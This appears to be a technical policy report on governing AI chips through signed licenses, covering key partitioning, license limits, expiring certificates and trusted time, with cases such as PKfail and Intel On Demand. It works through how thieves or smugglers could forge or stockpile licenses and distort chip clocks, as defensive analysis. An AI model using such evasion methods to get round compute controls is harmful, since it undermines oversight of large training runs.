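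A manufacturer could instead assign chips to the 50 partitions in rotation, by serial number, which would spread a shipment of consecutive chips just as evenly as random assignment. But somebody in the warehouse who knew the pattern could pick out every fiftieth chip and get chips that were all from the same partition.

Random assignment protects less against a thief who steals a key first and then looks for chips it works on. A license request has to reach the right issuer, so a chip's owner can probably find out which partition it is in. With one stolen key, the thief would have to check about 500,000 randomly chosen chips, a tenth of the whole fleet, to find 10,000 that the key works on. Smugglers could shorten the search by trading. If the key became public, smuggled chips from that partition would be worth more than others, and dealers would start sorting chips by partition.

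### Customer keys, regional keys and resale

An issuer can cut off a suspicious group of chips all at once by refusing a list of serial numbers, because each license names one chip. It doesn't need to divide the fleet by batch or customer to do this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for an alliance of chip-producing states, describes such a cutoff, in which chips slow down or stop without ongoing approval and the authorities would switch off the approval signal for a diverted batch. Records are also easy to keep when chips are assigned to partitions at random. Six bits are enough to number 50 partitions, so a table covering all 5 million chips takes up less than 4 megabytes.

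Reliability is a better argument for customer keys. Revoking a stolen key also stops the legitimately used chips in its partition, unless a spare key is ready. A company with its own key has a 1% chance each year of losing its whole fleet this way. Under random assignment, a company with 20,000 chips has some in every partition, so it has a 39.5% chance each year of losing at least 400 of them. Losing 400 chips can be nearly as disruptive as losing the whole fleet, because large training runs spread one computation over thousands of chips and may stall when a few drop out.

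The regulator can soften this by assigning whole servers to partitions. AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators. If each chip's partition is random, about 15% of servers, or some 370 of the company's 2,500, contain at least one chip from a revoked partition. If all eight chips in a server share a partition, the company loses only about 50 servers and can route work around them. One stolen key still unlocks about 400 chips. However, the manufacturer can't set a chip's partition until it knows which chips will go into the same server.

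Customer partitions also differ in size. If the largest buyer owned 1.5 million of the 5 million chips, compromising its key would expose 15 times as many chips as an equal partition would contain. The expected exposure would stay at 50,000 chips if every key had the same 1% risk of compromise, but thieves would have good reason to target the largest key first.

Regional keys suit governments that don't trust each other. Aarne and Petrie consider having rival blocs build security components for each other's chips. They advise against it for the processor that checks licenses, because one bloc could plant flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips. A bloc that held the license key for its rival's chips could restrict them without any hidden flaw, by refusing to sign licenses. Regional keys avoid that problem, but they divide the fleet into a few very large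 partitions. With five equal regions, each theft of a regional key would expose 1 million chips. A chip lawfully moved to another region would also still depend on the issuer in the region it had left.

Resale causes similar trouble for customer keys, as an optional lock on AMD processors shows. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes Platform Secure Boot, which lets a motherboard manufacturer tie a processor to its own firmware. AMD ships the processor unlocked. A manufacturer that uses the feature permanently burns its ID and a hash of its public key into the processor's fuses, after which the processor won't work on another company's motherboard. Shen and Qin report that the great majority of motherboard makers leave the feature off, apart from a few that sell highly customized, pre-built machines. They don't give a reason, but a processor that works with only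 one brand of motherboard must be harder to sell used.

An AI chip with a permanent customer key would have the same drawback, because its second owner would rely on an issuer chosen for the first. Random partitions avoid this because the partition number contains no information about the chip's owner or location.

### AMD's per-chip and per-provider keys

AMD's server processors support both per-chip and per-customer keys. These keys sign attestations for SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for cloud customers' data, so they are used to verify machines rather than license them.

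The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) comes from a chip's unique secrets and its firmware version. The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) comes from a seed that AMD keeps for one cloud provider. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a different 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and processor generation. AMD's firmware specification explains how a provider's key gets onto a machine.

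1. The provider sends AMD's key server the chip's ID and a firmware version.
2. The server computes a secret from the provider's seed and that version.
3. It encrypts the secret under a transport key that it derives from a secret unique to the chip.
4. The provider loads the encrypted secret, and the chip can then sign with the provider's key.

Only the intended chip can decrypt the delivery in the third step, but all of the provider's machines with the same processor generation and firmware version get the same signing key. The provider's key is therefore a class key within its partition. The table follows from AMD's definitions, but AMD doesn't present the risks this way.

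| What a thief obtains | Machines the thief can impersonate |
|---|---|
| One chip's key | One processor |
| One provider's key | Any of that provider's processors of one generation, with that firmware version or an older one |
| The seeds on AMD's key server | Processors of every provider that has enrolled |

Providers have reasons to accept the greater risk. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential cloud computing, notes that a dedicated seed lets workloads move between a provider's machines. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, some providers also prefer to hide exactly which processor a customer is using, which the chip's own key reveals. Certificates for provider keys leave out the chip's ID. According to the primer, the two keys are equally good evidence that a report came from genuine AMD hardware.

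A chip's own key serves a regulator better than a provider's key, because the regulator has to tell chips apart to catch a copied key. A provider can set a machine to use only the provider's key, so the regulator would have to explicitly require the chip's own key.

Extracting a secret from one machine may also be enough to compromise the provider's key. *AMD SEV-SNP* mentions that researchers have extracted a chip's root secret on one processor generation. Since the transport key is also derived from a chip-unique secret, someone who did this on a provider's server might be able to decrypt the shared key. But a chip receives only the secret for its current firmware version and can't compute later ones, so verifiers can reject the stolen key by requiring newer firmware.

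Above the provider level, AMD gives each processor generation its own root key and its own intermediate key for certifying provider keys. However, the seeds all belong to one key distribution system, which AMD builds from HSMs, so a break-in there could affect every provider at once.

### Hardwired keys and fuses

Petrie wants separate keys for separate batches, but he also wants the license public key hardwired in mask ROM, which is memory whose contents are part of the circuit. A factory prints circuits through masks, which work like stencils, so all chips printed with one set of masks contain the same key. To give the next batch a different key, the factory has to change at least one mask. Petrie doesn't discuss this conflict or estimate what the extra masks would cost.

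A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 63 H100-sized chips. Ignoring defects, a partition of 100,000 chips needs about 1,600 wafers, after which the factory would switch to the next mask. The chips in each partition would then leave the factory around the same time, so a smuggler with 20,000 chips might need only one key.

The factory could instead have all 50 versions of the mask ready from the start and rotate through them. Factories usually process wafers in lots of 25, which yield about 1,600 chips of this size. If each lot used the next mask, a shipment of 20,000 consecutive chips would be spread over about 13 partitions, and one key would unlock about 1,600 of them, four times as many as with random assignment but far fewer than all 20,000.

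Fuses allow any assignment of keys to chips, because the factory burns them separately in each chip after printing. Petrie avoids them for the public key because they allow mistakes and sabotage. Somebody at the programming station could burn in their own public key, and those chips would then accept that person's licenses. He does use fuses for the circuits that store secrets, assuming that a trusted facility programs them.

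There are ways to combine the two kinds of memory, though Petrie proposes none of them.

| Arrangement | What differs from chip to chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A different mask for each partition | The hardwired key | Chips from one partition may ship together |
| The public key in fuses | Hundreds of fuses in each circuit | Whoever programs the fuses can install their own key |
| All 50 public keys hardwired, with fuses selecting one | Eight fuses in each circuit | It nearly doubles the size of the circuit |
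| One hardwired root key, with the partition number in fuses | Eight fuses in each circuit | A stolen root key defeats every partition |

Selecting among hardwired keys looks like the most robust of these options against factory sabotage, because a dishonest worker can at most put a chip in the wrong partition. Fifty keys of the size Caliptra uses would need about 38,400 transistors, nearly doubling the size of each circuit, but an H100 has room for that.

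Eight fuses can record which of the 50 partitions a chip belongs to, with the factory burning exactly four on each chip. There are 70 ways to choose the four, and the circuit can reject any other count. An owner with the right equipment could burn another fuse but couldn't restore a burned one, so tampering would stop the circuit from working and wouldn't move it to another partition. Six fuses would be enough to number the partitions, but burning one more might then change the number to that of a partition whose key had leaked.

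The designer could also split the license-checking circuits between two keys, as with two root keys. Half would check licenses against a hardwired key shared by the whole fleet, and the other half against a partition key stored in fuses. A thief with one of the keys could satisfy at most half the circuits, as could a dishonest worker who burned in a false partition key.

### PKfail and the key that nobody replaced

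The fleet is divided only if each group of chips has different keys. Petrie expects chip designers to add his circuits as ready-made blocks from another company, as they do with many other circuits. Such a block might come with an example key for testing, and if several designers didn't replace it, their chips would all share that key.

Personal computers have had this problem. Secure Boot on a PC depends on a master key called the Platform Key, whose holder can change which software the computer will start. Each manufacturer is supposed to create its own. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies startup firmware to many of them, included a test key in its code. The key's certificate was labeled "DO NOT TRUST", but many manufacturers shipped computers with the key still in place.

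The security company Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024 and named it PKfail. Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* lists almost 900 affected devices. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection had an untrusted key. The oldest of these images dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. They contained only 22 different untrusted keys, and unrelated companies were using the same ones. The private half of one key had been on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in a file protected by a four-character password. Binarly suspects that an employee of a firm that builds devices for other brands posted it.

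Binarly then let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of 10,095 images contained an untrusted key. The leaked key was the most common, appearing in 230 images. Affected equipment included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. A manufacturer that guarded its own keys perfectly would still have been exposed, because the leak happened at a company it may never have dealt with.

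PC makers could repair much of this with firmware updates, and Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in early 2025. A test key hardwired into an AI chip would stay there for the life of the chip. But it is easy to detect. Binarly found the duplicates by extracting public keys from firmware and comparing them, which requires no secrets. A regulator could do the same with sample chips from every partition before they ship, and reject any chip whose key appears in another partition or in the supplier's example code. To read hardwired keys, inspectors would have to image the circuit, and Petrie already recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

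## Licenses limited in what they authorize

Dividing the fleet reduces the number of chips that accept licenses signed with a stolen key, but the thief can still sign any license for those chips. Limiting what a license can authorize reduces the value of each forgery, provided the limits are stored where the thief cannot change them.

### What each limit stops

Petrie's 2024 license contains a chip ID, an amount of work and a serial number. Petrie and Aarne would add a minimum firmware version. O'Gara and colleagues discuss cluster-size limits and location checks as separate mechanisms, but a regulator could write either into a license.

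| Limit | Misuse it stops | What the chip needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | Running many chips on one license | An ID that the owner cannot change |
| Amount of work | Running a chip forever on one license | A meter that the owner cannot slow down |
| Serial number | Loading a license twice | A permanent record of the last number used |
| Nonce | Loading a license twice, or saving up licenses | A random number generator |
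| Minimum firmware version | Running old firmware with a known flaw | A trustworthy version number |
| Cluster size | Linking more chips than the regulator approved | Proof of which chips it is linked to |
| Location | Using a chip after moving it | A signed answer from a trusted server nearby |

Serial numbers let an owner stockpile licenses and keep running the chip after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the regulator could require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licenses.

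A chip cannot work out its own location. The issuer can more easily check the location before signing, but a thief with the signing key would skip that check. The chip could instead require a second message from a nearby server that has its own key, so that the thief would need both keys.

Limiting the work each license authorizes does not stop a large training run. If an H100 runs 2 billion clock cycles and performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, Petrie's six-day example license lets it do $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions $10^{25}$ operations as a level that might trigger closer scrutiny of a training run. A company with 50,000 chips could reach that level in six days using one ordinary license per chip.

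A license could limit cluster size directly, but each chip would have to verify which others it was working with. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter besides clock cycles, including the data it exchanges with other accelerators. Because training across many chips needs a lot of that traffic, a license could allow many cycles but little traffic. This limit would be cruder, but each chip could enforce it alone.

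### Where a limit has to be

All of these limits restrict what someone can do with a license meant for somebody else. For example, a leaked six-day license for one chip authorizes at most six days of use on that chip. But someone who steals the signing key can choose the limits in any license they sign. To restrict what the thief can authorize, a designer has to set the maximum somewhere that the stolen key can't be used to change it.

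One place to set the limit is the issuer's certificate. When the root key certifies an intermediate key, the certificate can require that key's licenses to stay below a certain size. A thief who has only the intermediate key can't edit this requirement without invalidating the root's signature, but a thief who has the root key can sign a new certificate that omits it.

The chip's own logic can also limit what a license authorizes. A maximum built into the circuits applies to every license, whichever key signed it. If the maximum is in firmware, as it would be in Petrie's 2024 design, an attacker with a stolen firmware-signing key can still defeat it.

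Arm's Authenticated Debug Access Control (ADAC), which controls access to a chip's debugging functions, already puts limits in certificates. Trusted Firmware's *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)* describes it as a way to give authorized people access to narrowly defined parts of a device. An engineer presents a chain of certificates and a signed token that lists the requested permissions. One test in Trusted Firmware's *PSA ADAC Scenarios* uses a token that lists a permission its certificates exclude. The device should accept the token as authentic but withhold the permission. Other tests check that the device rejects certificates meant for a different role or a different stage of the device's life.

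### A maximum allowance in all three places

Petrie's 2024 design requires only that a license's allowance be "reasonable (e.g., not negative)". Petrie doesn't specify how the chip stores the allowance, but if it uses a signed 64-bit number, the largest allowance someone with a stolen key could grant would last 146 years.

Suppose the regulator normally grants $10^{15}$ cycles, or 5.8 days. The issuer's certificate allows at most $A_{\text{cert}} = 2 \times 10^{15}$, and the chip's circuits allow at most $A_{\text{chip}} = 5 \times 10^{15}$. The chip's maximum is the loosest because nobody can raise it later. The chip accepts an allowance $a$ only if

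$$0 < a \leq \min(A_{\text{cert}}, A_{\text{chip}})$$

The table shows how long one license could run a chip if the designer used only one of the three limits.

| Where the limit is | Leaked license | Stolen intermediate key | Stolen root key |
|---|---|---|---|
| License only | 5.8 days | 146 years | 146 years |
| Certificate | 5.8 days | 11.6 days | 146 years |
| Chip | 5.8 days | 29 days | 29 days |

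However, a thief can sign more than one license and, if licenses use serial numbers, can sign them all in advance. Running a chip for five years takes 64 licenses of 29 days each, so 20,000 diverted chips need about 1.3 million. A server that signs 58 licenses a second would finish in about six hours. The chips would then keep running even if the thief lost the key, so the maximum on each license would achieve almost nothing.

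Nonces change this, because the thief can't sign a license until the chip has produced the number that the license must match. The thief then needs a working key at every renewal. Once the chips stop accepting the key, each can use only its remaining allowance. The 20,000 diverted chips could still do $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations with 29 days each, twice the level that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, but only $4 \times 10^{24}$ with 5.8 days each. In this example, the chip's maximum allowance should therefore be closer to that of an ordinary license than to a month.

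The maximum also has to apply to the chip's total balance. Otherwise, the thief could load many licenses in a row, each answering a new nonce, and build up years of running time before the key stopped working. If $B$ is the current balance, the rule when a license arrives is

$$B \leftarrow \min(B + a,\; A_{\text{chip}})$$

The 2024 design avoids this problem because the chip opens a new license only at startup or when its meter reaches zero. In the 2025 off-switch, each valid license raises a circuit's balance "by a specified amount". Petrie does not say whether that amount is written in the license or built into the circuit. Building it into the circuit would be safer because a thief could not then inflate it by changing the license.

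The size of the counter can itself limit how much a license authorizes. A 50-bit counter can only count to about $1.13 \times 10^{15}$, which takes 6.5 days if it counts clock cycles at 2 GHz. This works as long as the counter stops when full instead of wrapping around to zero.

### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold processors that check licenses. Its On Demand program let owners of certain server processors pay to switch on features already in the silicon, such as circuits for compression, encryption or moving data. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as an already deployed licensing system. According to TechSpot, Intel archived the program's public code repository on 10 November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company is discontinuing the program.

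The license format, which Intel (2022) published, has these main fields:

- the type of license, either a one-time upgrade or a metered one
- a 64-bit license ID, which Intel can use to track the license and perhaps move it to another processor
- the inventory number of the processor it is for
- a list of codes for the features to switch on

According to the Linux kernel documentation, the owner first loads a certificate for the signing key, which the processor itself uses to authenticate each license. The processor stores a 384-bit hash of the computer manufacturer's key. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting* lists error messages for a license with the wrong processor number, a license that is already installed and a processor with no memory left for more licenses. The processor accepts a limited number of failed attempts before someone has to switch it off and on again.

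Someone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could write a license for any processor that accepts the key and switch on every feature in the list. The license format has no expiry date or usage limit, and even a metered license only makes the processor count how long each feature runs, so the owner could keep using a forged license indefinitely. The processor can attest to the contents of its license memory, so Intel could find forgeries by comparing the license IDs with its sales records, but only on machines whose owners allow the check.

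The thief still couldn't do anything not on the list of features. An AI chip could use a similar list, with entries that might allow it to run alone, work with up to seven other chips or work with up to 1,000. Each license would specify one entry. A thief would always choose the most permissive one, so a manufacturer could leave it off the list in chips meant for less trusted buyers.

### Apple's authorization of each device

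Apple signs a separate approval each time somebody installs system software on an iPhone or iPad. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the steps.

1. The device sends Apple's server a cryptographic measurement of each part of the software, a nonce and the device's unique chip number.
2. The server compares the measurements with the versions that Apple currently permits.
3. If they match, the server adds the chip number and signs the result.
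4. When the device starts, it checks that the signature is Apple's and that it covers both this software and this chip number.

The chip number stops an owner from copying an old approval from one device to another, and the nonce stops them from saving an approval for later. When Apple discovers a flaw in an old version, it can prevent new installations by removing that version from the server's list, without sending anything to the devices. However, a device always needs a connection to Apple to update.

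The list of permitted versions is on the server, so it restricts people who send requests but not a thief who copies the signing key. The thief could approve an old version with known flaws for any chip number, and an owner who wanted that version could then install it. If the server's signature is the only one on the software, the thief could also approve altered software.

An AI chip issuer could put a similar check inside its HSM, which would refuse to sign any license above a set size. An intruder who controlled the server sending requests, as at DigiNotar, then couldn't get a larger license signed. The check wouldn't help if the intruder copied the key out of the HSM.

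On Macs, Apple enforces the current list only if the owner has chosen the "Full Security" setting. A governed AI chip couldn't offer its owner that choice.

### OpenTitan's usage constraints

OpenTitan lets a signer restrict startup software to particular chips. According to OpenTitan's *Manifest Format*, a draft specification, each signed software image has a header that can name a 256-bit device ID, two manufacturing states (one for the chip's creator and one for its owner) and a life-cycle state, such as testing or production. Selector bits show which of these limits apply.

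OpenTitan's *Software APIs* explains that the chip's permanent startup code reads the real values from the hardware, masks out those the signer has not selected, and uses the result to verify the image. Verification fails on a chip whose selected values differ from those the signer specified.

The selector bits can select each of the eight 32-bit pieces of the device ID individually. If a manufacturer used one piece for a batch number, a signer could restrict an image to one batch without listing every chip in it. An AI chip license could use the same method to cover a whole server or partition.

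The chip checks the limits in an image's header, but whoever signs the image chooses them. A thief with the signing key can therefore leave every limit unselected, and the image will run on every chip that trusts the key. The header can't switch off the life-cycle check on the key itself. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* places that check in the chip's startup code, so a stolen test key is still useless on a production chip.

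### The cost of finer limits

The chip needs code or circuitry to read each additional limit in a license, and an attacker chooses the input. If the chip misreads the length of a field, for example, a malformed license can overwrite the memory that holds the usage meter. OpenTitan reduces this danger with a fixed layout, in which the device ID always starts at byte 388. Caliptra does the same for its certificates.

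Putting the reader in permanent circuitry protects it from a stolen firmware-signing key, but it also makes mistakes permanent. Trusted Firmware's *ADAC implementation for RSE platform* describes this conflict. Ideally, the designers would have checked debugging requests early in startup, when nobody could tamper with the result. But the first startup stage had little memory and its flaws could never be repaired, so they moved authentication to software that runs later and left the bootloader to apply the permissions. Baker and colleagues add that, because the same AI chip does both the work and the checking, improving the security features may mean delaying or changing the whole chip, against the manufacturer's commercial interest.

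Limits added after the chips have shipped can also cause mistakes. In Intel's format, each feature code comes with 28 reserved bytes that the signature covers but the firmware ignores, which makes the format easy to extend. But if an AI chip regulator later put a cluster-size limit in bytes like these, older chips would accept the license and ignore the limit. The chip should reject any license with a limit it cannot interpret, even though some honest owners would then have to update before they could use new licenses.

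An issuer also learns more about its customers when its licenses have finer limits. To get an activation key for Intel On Demand, a Lenovo customer had to enter the machine's type and serial number as well as the processor's number, according to Lenovo's *Enabling Intel On Demand Features*. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that issuers could require license applicants to state the chip's owner, purpose and location. His 2025 paper raises the possibility of licenses that work only for specific AI models or approved workloads. Anyone issuing those would learn which company was running which model, on how many chips and when. O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving a regulator too much information and control could hinder legitimate business and restrict personal freedoms.

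The data that leaves the chip is also a concern. Petrie estimates that his 2025 design would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request, though with 10,000 circuits and 128-bit nonces the total would be 160 kilobytes. This might worry companies that keep their data centers disconnected from the internet, because stolen data could be disguised as random numbers and nobody could tell the difference by looking.

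### Which limits belong in silicon

A limit is a good candidate for building into the chip's hardware if the chip can check it without outside help, the check is simple, and the right value is unlikely to change during the chip's life. The maximum balance meets all three conditions and needs almost no extra circuitry, because the chip already needs a counter. Checking that a license matches the chip's ID or nonce also qualifies, as does a rule about which key may sign which type of message. Storm-0558 was able to use a consumer key to access government email because that last kind of check was missing.

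A ceiling on the total computation in a training run belongs in a certificate or an updatable rule, not in silicon. No single chip can measure that total, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold outdated, so they propose that experts revise it regularly. However, a thief with the right key could raise a ceiling stored this way. A chip's location doesn't belong in silicon either, because the chip depends on a server to establish it, but the silicon could contain a fixed rule that the chip must receive a message from such a server.

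A limit on cluster size is harder to set because the largest legitimate clusters keep growing. A single ceiling for every chip would soon be too low for honest developers or too high to matter. A manufacturer could instead make a separate version of a chip that can never exchange data quickly with more than seven others. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such fixed clusters among their proposed controls. Someone who stole every license key could run any number of these chips but would struggle to combine them for a large training run. The limit would have to cover every fast connection on the chip, including the one to its host computer, which O'Gara and colleagues list as another route for distributed training. The limit would also lower the chip's resale value, because no later license could remove it.

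## Licenses and certificates that expire quickly

A maximum allowance built into the chip limits what one forged license can authorize, but a thief can sign another when the first runs out. The damage ends only when chips stop accepting the stolen key and have used up the allowances in any licenses signed with it. How soon that happens depends on how often chips need a new license and whether the thief can prepare licenses in advance.

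### Petrie's security blocks

The 2025 off-switch consists of thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, in each AI chip. Each one is a dead man's switch, meaning it stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission. Petrie prefers this to a shutdown command because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

Every block performs a small task that the chip needs to function, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right based on the first bit of its address.

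1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and it refuses to do its job.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner would probably pass on to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a license for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it adds to its allowance.
5. It subtracts one from the allowance for each operation. At zero, it stops working until it gets another license.

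When some of the blocks stop, the chip's calculations come out wrong. An attacker would therefore have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The random number generator can be tiny; one published design uses about 70 transistors. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches one from any earlier license at about $10^{-25}$. The inputs he lists (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, two licenses a day, five years) give about $10^{-26}$, so the design is slightly safer than he claims.

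### Making licenses in advance

Because Petrie's 2024 design relies on serial numbers, an intruder can sign years of licenses in advance without copying the key. In Petrie's example, each license lets a chip run for 5.8 days, so one chip needs 316 licenses to run for five years, and 20,000 diverted chips need about 6.3 million. If an intruder controlled the issuer's server for an hour and its HSM signed 2,000 licenses a second, it would sign them all in 53 minutes. The chips could then run for five years on the saved licenses, with no further access to the server.

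With random nonces and a cap on each chip's balance, an intruder who gets an hour of access can run each of the 20,000 chips for only 5.8 days. To run them longer, the intruder has to break in again with new nonces within that time.

Nonces alone do not stop a thief who copies the key out of the HSM, because the thief can answer them at any time. However, the thief must then run a licensing service. If each chip has 1,000 blocks, every renewal for 20,000 chips takes 20 million signatures, which is a nuisance but which ordinary servers can easily handle.

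Only unpredictable nonces stop a thief from signing licenses in advance. Petrie also describes blocks with no random number generator, which build each nonce from the block's ID and a count of the licenses it has used. These nonces never repeat, so an owner cannot reuse a license. But a thief can list a block's next 1,800 nonces and sign licenses for all of them in one session. A chip that mixes both kinds of block is still safe from this attack, because the blocks with random nonces would stop working.

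A faulty generator would have the same effect. If an attacker could limit it to a million different outputs, a million licenses would cover every block with that fault, because these licenses are tied to a nonce rather than to a specific chip. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to make this harder.

### The exposure window

With unpredictable nonces, a thief's best move is to sign one last license for each chip just before the chips stop accepting the key. If $T_d$ is the time from the theft until the issuer detects it, $T_r$ the time from then until chips reject the old key, and $L$ the running time that one license allows, the exposure window is

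$$W = T_d + T_r + L$$

The formula assumes that the chip caps its balance at one license's allowance. An unlimited allowance makes $L$ infinite, so the formula no longer works. The thief then needs only one license per chip, and the issuer cannot revoke it afterward. Licenses made in advance have a similar effect, since 316 of them work like one license that lasts 316 times as long.

An intermediate key's certificate can limit the first two terms. If it expires after a time $C$, chips reject the stolen key at that point even if nobody has noticed the theft:

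$$W \leq \min(T_d + T_r,\; C) + L$$

In 2023, Microsoft took 40 days from the first known break-in to invalidate the key that Storm-0558 had stolen. The table shows exposure windows in days, using that figure for $T_d + T_r$ and assuming that the thief gets the key on the first day of its certificate.

| One license lasts | No expiring certificate | 30-day certificate | 7-day certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
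| 1 day | 41 | 31 | 8 |
| 30 days | 70 | 60 | 37 |
| 91 days | 131 | 121 | 98 |

Replacing quarterly licenses with daily ones removes 90 days from every column. Going from daily to hourly licenses would remove only another 23 hours, so once licenses last about a day, it is better to shorten the certificate's life instead. If a theft happens halfway through a certificate's life, the thief has only the remaining half, which brings the best case down to four and a half days.

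The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The example fleet of 20,000 diverted chips, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, would reach that level in about 14.5 days. Of the nine combinations in the table, only daily licenses with a seven-day certificate keep the thief below it.

The entries in the column without certificates are too optimistic for smuggled chips. They are correct only if chips are notified when the issuer replaces a key, and a smuggler has no reason to pass on that notice. For those chips, $T_r$ could be as long as the chip's lifetime, however quickly the issuer detects the theft of the key. The certificate columns do not have this problem, provided that the chip can detect when a certificate has expired.

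Each new certificate also has to be for a new key. *Atlas* (2026), a proposal for managing certificates on internet-connected devices, renews a device's certificate but keeps its existing public key. If an issuer did the same for an intermediate key, each renewal would also extend the access of anyone who had stolen the key. The next key should be on a different server from the current one, so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

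Weekly certificates would require taking the root key out of its vault 52 times a year instead of four. The root key's holders could still meet quarterly if they certified 13 weekly keys at once and released each key to the issuing server only when its week began.

### How a chip can tell that a certificate has expired

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes operating licenses for existing AI chips. Each license contains an expiry date and can be delivered to isolated chips on a physical drive. The chip needs the current date to enforce the expiry, but the owner controls every machine that could supply it.

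Some devices do not check expiry dates. *Missed Opportunities* (2022), a survey of security in industrial equipment, found 3,062 machines presenting expired certificates. It infers that the devices connecting to them do not check expiry, since they would otherwise refuse to connect.

A protected clock is the most direct solution. Petrie and Aarne include a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for the guarantee processor in flexHEG. *SvTPM* (2019) describes something close to one that Intel has built into its machines, a protected timer that reports seconds since a reference point, along with a marker value. If the marker changes, a program can no longer compare new readings with old ones. The timer measures only elapsed time, so a chip with a similar timer would also have to get the date from a trustworthy source, and get it again after any interruption.

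Research on trusted execution environments shows several ways for a machine's owner to distort time:

- The operating system can change the processor's time counter, according to *TriHaRd* (2025), and the software that manages virtual machines can shift or scale the readings they get.
- *Triad* (2023) points out that an attacker who controls the operating system can freeze a protected program for as long as they like. When the program resumes, it cannot tell how long it was stopped.
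- A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip, has its own clock. Its owner can make that clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025). At the slowest setting, a 30-day certificate would last 44 days.

A clock built into an AI chip's circuits could avoid the software attacks, but the owner still supplies the chip's power and usually the external timing signal that its clocks follow. Petrie (2024) suggests comparing several clocks on the chip to detect tampering. He adds that repeated readings help only if a mismatch carries a penalty, such as losing the rest of the license. A clock that keeps time without outside power needs a battery, and if the battery dies, the chip must either stop working or rely on an estimate of the time.

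An honest owner's clock can also be wrong. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) lists wrongly set clocks on users' computers as one cause of false expiry warnings on the web. On a governed chip, the same mistake would make a valid license look expired and stop the owner's work.

A one-way counter lets a chip reject old certificates without a clock. Each new certificate has a higher number than the last, and the chip permanently records the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower. This works well on an honest owner's chips, because the first license issued under the new certificate makes them reject the old one, but it does nothing if a smuggler never gives the chips a newer certificate. The counter also needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite. With one fuse per certificate, five years of certificates would use 260 fuses if issued weekly or 20 if issued quarterly.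 Petrie expects chips to have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare.

The chip can also get the date from a time server. It sends the server a nonce, and the server signs a reply containing the nonce and today's date. The time server must have its own key, because a thief who has stolen the license-signing key could put any date on a license, even one that includes the chip's nonce and is therefore certainly new.

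If the date is signed with a separate time key, a thief needs both that key and the intermediate key to keep using an expired certificate. The time key is relatively easy to steal because it must be available all day, but it cannot license a chip by itself. The Update Framework similarly limits what its most exposed key can do. The chip cannot use a date signed with the time key to check whether that key has expired, so a designer might hardwire the key into the chip and accept that nobody can revoke it.

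An owner can also request a date, hold the reply until after the certificate has expired, and then deliver it with a forged license. The chip would treat the earlier date as current. If the chip has only one nonce outstanding, the owner gains one extra license, because the next one needs a new date. The owner would have to keep the chip powered and waiting while holding the reply.

Of the three methods, requesting the date from a time server seems to suit Petrie's blocks best, because they already exchange nonces for licenses and have no battery. In the main design, they also have no permanent memory. However, each block would need to check an additional signature, and a chip that lost contact with the time server would stop even if its license issuer was still working.

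Under all of these methods, the license still measures work. A chip that stays switched on but idle keeps its allowance, so a forged daily license could still be usable months later, though the amount of computing it permits would not change. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator might secretly leave a chip unused to save up running time, and suggest requiring usage reports.

### Comparing licenses issued with licenses used

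Certificates that expire quickly limit the damage from a key theft that nobody notices. The issuer can also look for forged licenses, because it knows which licenses it has signed. If chips attest to the licenses they have used, any license they report that the issuer did not sign is a forgery.

The attestations that Petrie proposed in 2024 to prevent stockpiling could serve this purpose too. Suppose an issuer has sent a chip licenses 1 to 40, and the chip reports the highest ID it has used:

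| Chip's report | Likely meaning | Issuer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | One license in reserve | Send the next one |
| 22 | 18 licenses saved up, or the chip has been off | Send nothing until the owner has used some |
| 52 | Somebody forged at least one license | Treat the signing key as stolen |

A careful thief could avoid the last row by forging a license numbered 40 with a larger allowance and loading it in place of the real one. To catch this, the chip could keep a running hash of everything it has loaded. When it loads license $m_n$, it replaces the stored hash $h_{n-1}$ with

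$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, m_n)$$

The chip stores only the latest value, and the issuer can compute the same value from its own records. If a single license differs, the two hashes will not match. Petrie doesn't specify what the attestation would contain, so this is only one way to do it.

The 2025 blocks prevent stockpiling more simply, because no one can issue a license for a random nonce that hasn't been generated yet. But their main design has no permanent memory, so another part of the chip would have to keep the record. Petrie suggests that future blocks could produce a shared audit log, with each block attesting to the computations it allowed. To sign these attestations, the blocks would need secrets, which the main design deliberately does not store.

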